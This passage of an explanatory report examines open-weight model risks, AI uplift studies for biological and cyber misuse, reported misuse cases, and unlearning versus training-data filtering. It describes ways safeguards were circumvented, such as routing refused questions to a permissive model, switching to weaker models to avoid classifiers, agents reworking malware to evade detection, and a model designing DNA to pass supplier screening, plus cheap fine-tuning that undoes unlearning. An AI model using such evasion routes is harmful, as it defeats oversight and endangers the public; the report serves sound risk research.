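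Defenders can also use open-weight models without asking permission. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hosted models with strict classifiers often don't meet these defenders' needs, as security researchers found when Fable 5 was released. Moonshot argues that open access helps teams check old code that rarely gets a security review.

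Price matters to defenders with small budgets. On tasks that both models could solve reliably, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5.

There is also a political argument for open weights. If all strong models are hosted, a few companies decide who may use them and for what, and the governments that control those companies can overrule them. In June, Fable 5's users lost access to it for 18 days because of a dispute they had no part in. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have been affected. It could also keep its patients' records on site, and no supplier could change or retire the model it relied on. Özcan and colleagues point to a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America on the code-sharing site GitHub, which partly attributes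 the surge to the availability of open AI tools.

The argument about defence is the most contested. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Zhang adds that a defender has to cover every weakness because an attacker needs only one success, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that attackers would have the advantage, at least in the short term.

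Most of these benefits do not require the latest abilities. A year-old model can still run privately, support research and free a hospital from dependence on its supplier. Defence against new attacks is the main exception. These benefits are therefore a strong argument against a general ban on releasing weights, but a weaker one against delaying the release of models with new and dangerous abilities.

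### Marginal risk

Supporters of openness also reply that a model should not be blamed for harm that people could cause without it. Zhang traces this idea to Kapoor and colleagues (2024), who proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks, closed models and earlier open-weight models. If a model explains something that people could learn equally well from any library, its marginal risk is close to zero, however alarming the answer sounds.

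Judging a model by how much it adds to what is already available is sensible, and it corrects a fault in studies that show only that a model will discuss a dangerous subject. But the result depends on what counts as already available. Moonshot defended the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro by saying it was still less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months. The release adds little for someone who can get past those models' safeguards, but much more for someone who can't, because the right comparison is then with the help those models give with their safeguards working. Mythos 5 is an even less suitable baseline, because the public never had access to it.

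Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose a developer may publish a model if it scores no more than three points above the best open-weight model so far on some test of dangerous ability. Four such releases a year could raise the best open-weight score by 12 points without any of them breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in their study of gpt-oss, and recommended judging a model's absolute level of risk as well as the risk it adds (its marginal risk). Marginal risk helps to decide whether one release makes things worse, but developers also need to measure absolute risk to see when the whole series has gone too far.

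### Rules on releasing weights

The European Union's AI Act does not forbid developers from publishing model weights. It exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The accompanying voluntary Code of Practice notes that developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, it therefore encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

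American policy has a larger gap. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but, according to The Next Web, did not cover open-weight ones as of August 2026. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have called restricting release one of the strongest safeguards available, but that neither country has a clear procedure for deciding when to do so.

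Developers can set conditions in a licence, but these are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. They propose a tiered system in which a developer publishes a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable, and otherwise offers more limited access.

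A rule in one country would have a limited effect. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the closed models, and the best American one is about six months behind. If the United States alone banned the release of strong models, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be the best open-weight model, while a ban in China alone, if in place from the start, would have widened the gap to about six months.

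## How much misuse follows when the knowledge gets out?

How much misuse follows from bypassed safeguards or released weights depends on how many people attempt an attack, and on how much more the model helps them succeed than sources they could already find. Few people want to carry out an attack, and those who do must still turn what they learn into something that works before anyone stops them.

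### From access to harm

For a biological or chemical attack, the chain runs roughly like this:

1. Someone wants to cause serious harm and decides to try.
2. They get past a hosted model's safeguards, or use an open-weight model without any.
3. The model gives correct help that they could not easily have found elsewhere.
4. They have, or learn, the practical skill to do the work.
5. They obtain the materials and equipment.
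6. They escape detection for long enough to finish.

Failing at the second step does not end the attempt, because the person can carry on with books, papers and web searches. The number of extra successes due to the model is therefore

$$E = N \times b \times (m - s)$$

where $N$ is the number of people who try, $b$ is the share who get the model to help, $m$ is their chance of success with the model, and $s$ is their chance with ordinary sources.

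Suppose that 1,000 people try, that 1 per cent of them would succeed with ordinary sources and 2 per cent with a model, and that 10 per cent get past the hosted model's safeguards. These numbers are invented.

| Situation | Successes | Extra successes due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 10 | none |
| Hosted model, 10% get past the safeguards | 11 | 1 |
| Open-weight model, everyone can use it | 20 | 10 |
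| Open-weight model, but ordinary sources already give 2% | 20 | 0 |

The last row is the marginal-risk test in numbers: the model adds no misuse, because people can do equally well without it.

In the example, everyone who tries is equally able, which probably makes safeguards look better than they are. If the 100 people who get past them are the most skilled, with a 5 per cent chance of success on their own and 10 per cent with the model, the bypass adds five successes instead of one. Access to a model could also lead more people to try. If 1,200 people tried with an open-weight model, there would be 24 successes, 14 more than if there were no model. The count also leaves out the size of each attack, and a single release of a contagious pathogen could do more harm than thousands of frauds.

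### What novices gain on paper

Nobody can measure how often real attackers would succeed, so researchers give volunteers safer tasks that need similar skills and compare how well they do with AI models or with only the internet. Experiments from 2024 mostly found no significant benefit from using the models, but models were so much weaker then that those results are now mainly of historical interest.

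UK AISI had non-experts write protocols, which are step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher with a model than with the internet alone, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This does not make success almost five times likelier, because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)} = 4.7$$

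If 10 per cent of the internet group ($p_0$) had succeeded, for example, the model group's success rate ($p_1$) would be 34 per cent, or 3.4 times as high. If 40 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, the model group's rate would be 76 per cent, less than twice as high. Either would be a large gain on a task that normally takes an expert several hours.

Researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio tested a wider range of tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Ten of the novices, with backgrounds such as English or philosophy, alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical training and could program, and most of them did one long task, either with models or with only the internet. The models included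 OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The abstract describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is also a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with models, while experts without models scored 22.2 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

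Novices often did worse than the models they used. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 per cent, while novices with models scored 25.3 per cent. Some novices evidently failed to ask for the right help or rejected correct answers, so novices might gain more from the same models by learning to use them better.

The exception among the eight task sets was a long virology task for which the researchers gave every participant the scientific paper describing the method. Novices with models scored 53.4 per cent and novices without them 58.2 per cent, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues think the paper provided much of the help that a model would otherwise have given, which is the situation in the last row of the table above. The result is less reliable, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

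Nearly 90 per cent of participants who had access to models showed no sign of trouble with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse in realistic situations. That conclusion is too strong, because participants were answering test questions with models from 2025, and none of them were trying to obtain the most heavily guarded information.

### What happens in a laboratory

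The best evidence on practical work comes from a trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers.

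The participants had five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus commonly used in gene therapy, and measure genetic material. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which participants had used a model.

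The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed them, so the models made no detectable difference. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the model group and 55.3 per cent of the internet group succeeded ($P = 0.059$, just short of the usual standard for significance). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner.

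Completion rates were so low that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would finish. With the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is consistent with a slight decrease in success, no effect or a large increase, but a fivefold or tenfold increase on such tasks is unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

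The partial results suggest that the model gave some benefit. Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A real attacker who got further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen. But an attacker would also have to find a laboratory, buy the materials and avoid attention, and the trial included none of these.

### Why a better plan may not mean a better result

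The results of the written tests and the laboratory trial are more consistent than they seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of novices can write a feasible plan using the internet, and that 10 per cent of those can carry it out, so 1 per cent succeed overall. If a model raises only the first figure, to 34 per cent, as UK AISI's odds ratio would imply, overall success rises to 3.4 per cent. In a trial the size of Active Site's, that would mean about one success in the internet group and two or three in the model group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

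Laboratory work also requires skills that are hard to convey in text, such as keeping cells free of contamination and recognising by eye when they look unhealthy. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Participants could photograph their work and ask a model about it, but 40 per cent of the model group never did.

Wrong answers also cause more trouble in the lab. On the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A specialist might have caught these mistakes, but a novice could lose days before discovering them. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but both groups requested the correct ones at similar rates. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group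 became more convinced that a model would have helped.

Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells. This counts against the idea that using AI more makes people more skilled, though people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. For stronger ones, the most detailed public assessments come from the developers, and Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons:

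- CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and to use it.
- CB-2 covers new weapons. A model reaches it if it can stand in for the world's few leading specialists, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model and judges that it falls just short of CB-2, though it admits that it is hard to be fully confident either way. It thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers and materially improve an expert team's chances of developing a new biological weapon. It places the model below CB-2 only because it does not think this help would replace a leading specialist.

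The strongest evidence for CB-2 was an exercise in defending crops. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with experts in using AI and asked each pair to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs without a specialist did better than all the pairs with one. The pairs had 16 hours, and graders estimated that each plan would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

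With only six pairs, two non-specialist pairs would take the top two places one time in five even if specialist knowledge made no difference. The result makes a large advantage for specialists less likely, but it does not show that non-specialists do better with a model. Every pair used Mythos 5, so the graders could only estimate how much time it saved.

Non-experts got less from the model. Five teams of three planned a biological attack on paper and reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but the least on acquiring and producing the agent. Reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. In chemistry, too, people without relevant expertise produced plans that looked plausible but depended on untested physics and on production at a scale they could not reach.

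Anthropic says it kept Mythos 5 below CB-2 mainly because the model rarely had ideas that reviewers considered new and because its strategic judgement was poor. The model sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan and carried on anyway. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work, so the model could be more or less capable than Anthropic judged.

Anthropic has reached the same conclusion about later models. It placed Mythos 5.1 between the same two thresholds in September 2026, with some uncertainty, and did not apply CB-2 to Mythos 5.2 in November. In the exercises for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days without AI, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review that quotes these results, agrees with the decision but asks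 what score would have changed it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the judgement depends largely on exercises with human participants. These exercises are slow and small, and without a published cut-off, the decision depends on how Anthropic's staff interpret the results.

### Five cases in biology

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could contribute to weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no developer had published such evidence from its own platform before. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

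| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, at a military institute | Edited later research documents | Blocked work on the grant application |
| How avian influenza adapts to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
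| How orthopoxviruses, a group that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, as the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| A catalogue of animal venoms, with software to improve their properties | Helped build both | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the designs and with deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

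In the chikungunya case, the researchers reached Claude through a platform that resold access to dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve. When Claude refused a question, the platform's developer arranged for a competitor's more permissive model to answer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, and the operator was back within days. The classifiers stopped Claude from answering, but the researchers could still get their answers elsewhere.

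The avian influenza case is more encouraging. Classifiers on stronger models blocked the work, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 instead. Anthropic judged the help from these two models to be mostly clerical. The orthopoxvirus application, by contrast, came from Opus 5, which Anthropic treats as a CB-1 model.

None of the five cases shows that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm, and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat due to Claude. The same research could lead to vaccines, painkillers or earlier warning of a pandemic. The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* calls the cases "potential plots", which goes further than the evidence Anthropic published, but it also quotes Anthropic's head of threat intelligence,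 Jacob Klein, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced".

The cases can't show how common such work is either, because Anthropic picked them for being notable. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Nobody knows how much the scientists would have achieved without Claude, and they were all trained researchers, so the cases don't show what novices could do. Anthropic concludes that developers should offer the strongest biological abilities only to vetted users. That conclusion suits its own plans, but the reasoning is sound. Classifiers work from the request, and in the last three cases the request would have looked much the same whether the purpose was medical or military.

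### Is knowledge or practical skill the bottleneck?

How much misuse follows when hazardous knowledge gets out depends on who is trying to use it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the need for specialised expertise was one of the main historical barriers to biological weapons, and that models may be lowering it. The opposing view is that information was never the hard part, and that a lack of skill, materials and equipment will still stop most people.

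In an invented example, a novice and an expert each have a 20 per cent chance of getting the knowledge right. The novice has a 5 per cent chance of managing everything else and the expert has an 80 per cent chance, so their overall chances of success are 1 and 16 per cent. If a model made the knowledge perfect, those chances would rise to 5 and 80 per cent. Both people would be five times as likely to succeed, but the help would add 4 successes per 100 novices and 64 per 100 experts. Novices still matter because there are so many more of them.

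For novices, the evidence so far suggests that skill and materials are the main bottleneck. Active Site gave its participants a stocked laboratory, eight weeks and no need for secrecy, and about 94 per cent still failed to complete the central tasks. But in the same trial, more than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow human cells, which experts had thought would be difficult without a teacher. Assembling DNA was much harder, partly because participants needed correct sequences and the models of 2025 supplied wrong ones, a failure of knowledge that better models can fix. Specialists who tested Mythos 5 rated its design work highly, although they found errors that would have ruined an experiment. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with a model that strong, so the 2025 results may understate what novices could do now.

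Experts already know how to work in a laboratory and can recognise many of a model's mistakes. They often lack knowledge from neighbouring fields, or the time to gather it, and Mythos 5 was most helpful in supplying this knowledge in Anthropic's exercises. Knowledge is therefore a more plausible bottleneck for a biologist moving into a new speciality than for a beginner. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, though, because the exercises ended with written plans that nobody tried to carry out.

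States have laboratories, money and staff, and some built biological weapons long before AI existed. Their chance of success with ordinary sources ($s$ in the earlier formula) is already high, so a model adds few successes with known weapons. It could still help them develop new weapons or use fewer people. A smaller staff makes a secret programme easier to hide, because anyone who understands the project may reveal it. The Soviet Union's secret programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, and one of its leaders revealed it after he defected in 1992.

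States are also the hardest to keep out. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It saw no sign that states were making this a priority.

A case involving conventional weapons shows that practical testing remains a barrier even for people with skills and equipment. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while developing guided weapons. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Claude could not prevent the failure, but it may have shortened the time to the next attempt. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had produced a working weapon.

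### Why cyberattacks are different

Unlike a biological attack, an attack on a computer system doesn't require a laboratory, a pathogen or manual skill. Software is both the plan and the tool, and an AI agent can write it, run it, read the error messages and try again. Getting useful help from the agent therefore largely covers the separate steps of acquiring practical skill and materials.

The number of attempts matters most here. If each attempt were independent and had a 1 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), a biologist who can manage five attempts would have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while a hacker whose agents make 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance. In practice, the attempts are not fully independent, since one good defence can defeat them all.

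Unlike the biology cases, the cyber cases in Anthropic's report include completed attacks with real victims. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products could no longer detect it. Humans chose the targets and adjusted the agents' instructions. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

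Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software company and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. The cases support this for speed and scale, but they do not measure how much AI added to the attackers' abilities, because there is no comparable group of attackers without AI. Russian intelligence and ShinyHunters were already breaking into networks before they used Claude. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises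 an earlier Anthropic report. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3 per cent had used AI to write malicious software or similar tools. This figure covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, and does not show how many it missed or how many attacks succeeded.

The attackers in the September report used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which it attributes to their stronger safeguards. Attackers may also have found the older models good enough. Serious cyber misuse did not require the most capable model, so a strategy that guards only the newest abilities is poorly suited to preventing it.

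### Barriers outside the model

Society can also stop misuse at steps that don't involve AI. Many biology projects need custom-made DNA, and suppliers can screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. This check applies whether the customer learned what to order from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

This gives outside barriers an advantage over a model's safeguards. In the example with 1,000 people, suppose that screening and similar controls stop 90 per cent of those who would otherwise succeed. With an open-weight model, successes then fall from 20 to 2. A guarded hosted model with no outside controls would still leave 11, because its safeguards don't stop the ten people who would have succeeded without the model.

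Models might weaken these barriers too. If AI help allowed one person in five to get past the outside controls instead of one in ten, the successes would double from 2 to 4. Anthropic tests for this by asking a model to design DNA that suppliers' screening would miss. Mythos 5 produced workable designs that passed at least one screening method for 2 of 10 pathogens. This fell short of Anthropic's lower level of concern, which requires all 10. The company is unsure how well the scores predict real success, but concludes that its models can sometimes evade certain screening criteria.

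Controls on other goods have a similar problem. In one of the conventional-weapons cases, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries for European-made equipment that Russia could not buy directly, and to write enquiries that concealed the real customer. Anthropic found this hard to detect because each request looked like ordinary office correspondence. Suppliers receive the same harmless-looking enquiries, so they also have to check who the buyer is and where the goods will end up.

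## Can the hazardous knowledge be left out of a model or removed from it?

A developer can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data, or remove it after training, which is called unlearning. If either method worked completely, an attacker would get no useful hazardous knowledge by jailbreaking the model or by downloading it and training away its refusals. Filtering has come closer to this than unlearning, but an attacker may be able to undo its effect for tens of dollars.

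### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

It is hard to tell from a single question whether a model is refusing to answer or lacks the knowledge to, but the difference matters once people attack the model. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group EleutherAI about its own filtering experiment, argues that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help if it knows nothing about the subject.

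Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference precisely. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second model, trained in a world where the organisation dates from 1949. If unlearning has truly removed the date from both models, their weights should not differ in any predictable way:

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

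Here $\theta$ is the trained weights, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and $Y$ is the correct answer. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. If it is zero, someone who studied the weights could do no better than guess.

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. They made models unlearn sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained them on four-fifths of the facts and asked about the rest. Knowing when one event happened does not reveal when another did, so any answers that came back must have been in the weights all along. The models recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy they would have had without unlearning, so all three methods tested had mostly hidden the facts rather than removing them.

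### How RMU works

One of the three was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with their WMDP test. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it on to the next layer. RMU trains the model further so that hazardous text produces a meaningless representation while ordinary text produces the same one as before. In simplified form, the training minimises

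$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous } x}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary } x}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert^2$$

where $h_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $h_{\text{new}}(x)$ are the representations of text $x$ before and after unlearning. The first term pushes the representation of hazardous text towards a random direction $u$, with strength $c$. The second penalises any change to the representation of ordinary text, and $\alpha$ sets how much that matters. An early version of the method, called CUT, used a direction that led from expert knowledge towards a beginner's instead of a random one.

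The early version looked very effective. It lowered the biology score of Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights, from 76.3 to 30.9 per cent, where guessing gives 25, and lowered its score on a broad test of general knowledge by only about four points. An automated attack that had quickly got answers from the original model produced only gibberish from the altered one, even after seven hours. But Li and colleagues ran that attack on just two questions, and it changed only the prompt, whereas someone who has the weights can change those too.

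The same method caused Zephyr-7B, a smaller model, to lose its knowledge of ordinary virology. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

### Why unlearning comes undone

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports an outside test of RMU and another method. The researchers trained the altered models further on general web text that was not selected for biology. In most cases, 100 steps fully restored the biology scores. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of text, so 100 steps is very little training. General web text could hardly have taught the models expert virology so quickly, which suggests that the knowledge was still in them.

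Other tests had similar results. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which training on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. The researchers who ran it concluded that existing unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge and are about as easy to undo as refusal training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on EleutherAI's experiment, reports that researchers had consistently undone earlier tamper-resistant methods within several hundred training steps.

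*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes the underlying mechanism as poorly understood, but RMU's design offers a partial explanation. Li and colleagues adjusted only three neighbouring layers, so most of the weights that store facts probably did not change, and further training only had to undo the disturbance.

Changing more of the model brings other problems. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), both of Reflection AI, looked for a method that would remove one ability, leave related abilities intact and survive an attack. As stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, they used harmless subjects, including geography, film directors and the programming language Perl, and they tested models with up to 8 billion weights. None of the methods they tried met all three requirements.

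In the Perl experiments, Proud and Fram applied RMU to a single layer and removed about half of the model's Perl ability without measurably harming its ability in two other programming languages, Python and Bash. Eight training examples then restored at least half of what the model had lost. When they altered all 36 layers, the model's Perl ability collapsed too suddenly to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems it could solve fell from 45.5 to 11.4 per cent in six steps. In three of five further runs, RMU did unacceptable damage to the model's Bash ability before it had reduced its Perl ability enough. Proud and Fram then added Bash to the material that RMU was supposed to protect, but all five of the next runs still damaged the model's Bash ability.

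Hidden knowledge can easily look like missing knowledge in a test. Proud and Fram trained two models to withhold certain geography facts, and the models refused all 159 direct questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. When the researchers tested recognition instead of recall, with the right place among the options, the models picked it about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the model without this training.

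Saving a model can undo part of the unlearning. Released models usually store each weight with fewer digits than developers use in training, and rounding can erase small changes. With two gentler unlearning methods, the drop in the model's confidence in correct Perl answers was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than during training. A developer who tests only the training version could therefore release a model that has forgotten much less than the test suggested.

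### Filtering the training data in Deep Ignorance

Filtering the training data avoids the problem of finding knowledge in the weights, because the model is never trained on the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages. The first uses a list of keywords that another AI model compiled from about 24,000 documents on biology related to biological weapons. Documents with fewer than two of the keywords stay in the training data. This check takes almost no computation and passes about 92 per cent of documents. In the second stage, a small classifier uses the content of the remaining documents to select which to remove. For example, a hospital's leaflet on handwashing could mention several pathogens and still pass.

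Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computation needed to train the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 specialised chips.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For most of the filtered models' training, they used the keyword list alone and removed every document it flagged, 8.42 per cent of the total. For roughly the last tenth of training, they kept this rule for one version, which removed 9.36 per cent of documents. For another, they added the classifier, which reduced the share removed to 4.96 per cent. The keyword list had evidently flagged many documents that the classifier labelled harmless.

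The researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, nearly twice the score for guessing, so they changed the test before measuring the effect of filtering. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They also showed no apparent loss in reading, common sense or general knowledge. The researchers tested general knowledge on 53 subjects, leaving out four that were close to the filtered material.

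The filtered models also resisted tampering much better. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. Even training on Wikipedia articles soon defeated circuit breaking, because unrelated text can uncover knowledge that a model still has. The filtered models had never had the hazardous knowledge, so the same training did not change their scores on hazardous biology.

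### The price of putting the knowledge back

The 10,000 steps used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the text in the model's original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not very much, and that someone with the skill and equipment for 100 steps could easily continue for thousands.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run would cost about $50 in computer time. At the same rate, 100 steps would cost 50 cents. Filtering can therefore make an attack a hundred times more expensive and still leave its cost at only about $50.

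O'Brien and colleagues expect the training text to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the computing power. They note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to create, and suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. The comparison is weak, because Li and colleagues give that sum as the cost of writing exam questions, while the attack used existing documents. But the argument may hold for the most dangerous material, which is harder to find than the harmless stand-ins in these tests. Nobody has measured how much of this material an attacker would need.

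The size of filtering's advantage is also disputed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, used a different attack set-up and found that the filtered Deep Ignorance model matched the unfiltered one on the questions used in training after fewer than 300 steps. On other questions, the filtered model scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered one 60 per cent, but three runs are too few to tell whether that gap is real.

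Rosati and colleagues also prove that a model with no information about the removed material can still relearn it quickly. Similarly, a doctor and a lawyer may both know nothing about a new drug, but the doctor will need less time to learn about it. Meeting Deeb and Roger's condition therefore establishes that a fact is missing, but not how long the model would take to learn it.

### Supplying the missing text

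A filtered model can still use hazardous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, written so that a non-expert would find them hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, and adding it to a filtered model combined the strengths of both methods. No combination of defenses worked when the researchers both trained the models further and gave them the abstracts.

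Many AI systems now search the web, so a filter may achieve little if the documents it removed are online. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine without the model, so the model would add little. The uplift study by Zhang and colleagues partly supports this, since novices who had the key scientific paper did about as well without a model as with one.

Their reply is less convincing for the tacit knowledge that a model pieces together from many sources during training. A filtered model would have to find the pieces first, which is probably a real handicap in a brief conversation but less of one for an AI agent that can search for hours.

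### Filtering individual words

Removing whole documents is crude, because a harmless article can contain one hazardous paragraph and a hazardous article can contain a lot of ordinary science. Models also learn from fragments. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives this result as one reason to filter token by token.

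Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a closely related field. A small classifier labelled each token using the text on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or to malicious software. In the stricter of two versions, they replaced every medical token with a blank. In the milder version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model did not learn to predict them.

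They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and measured the effect as a slowdown:

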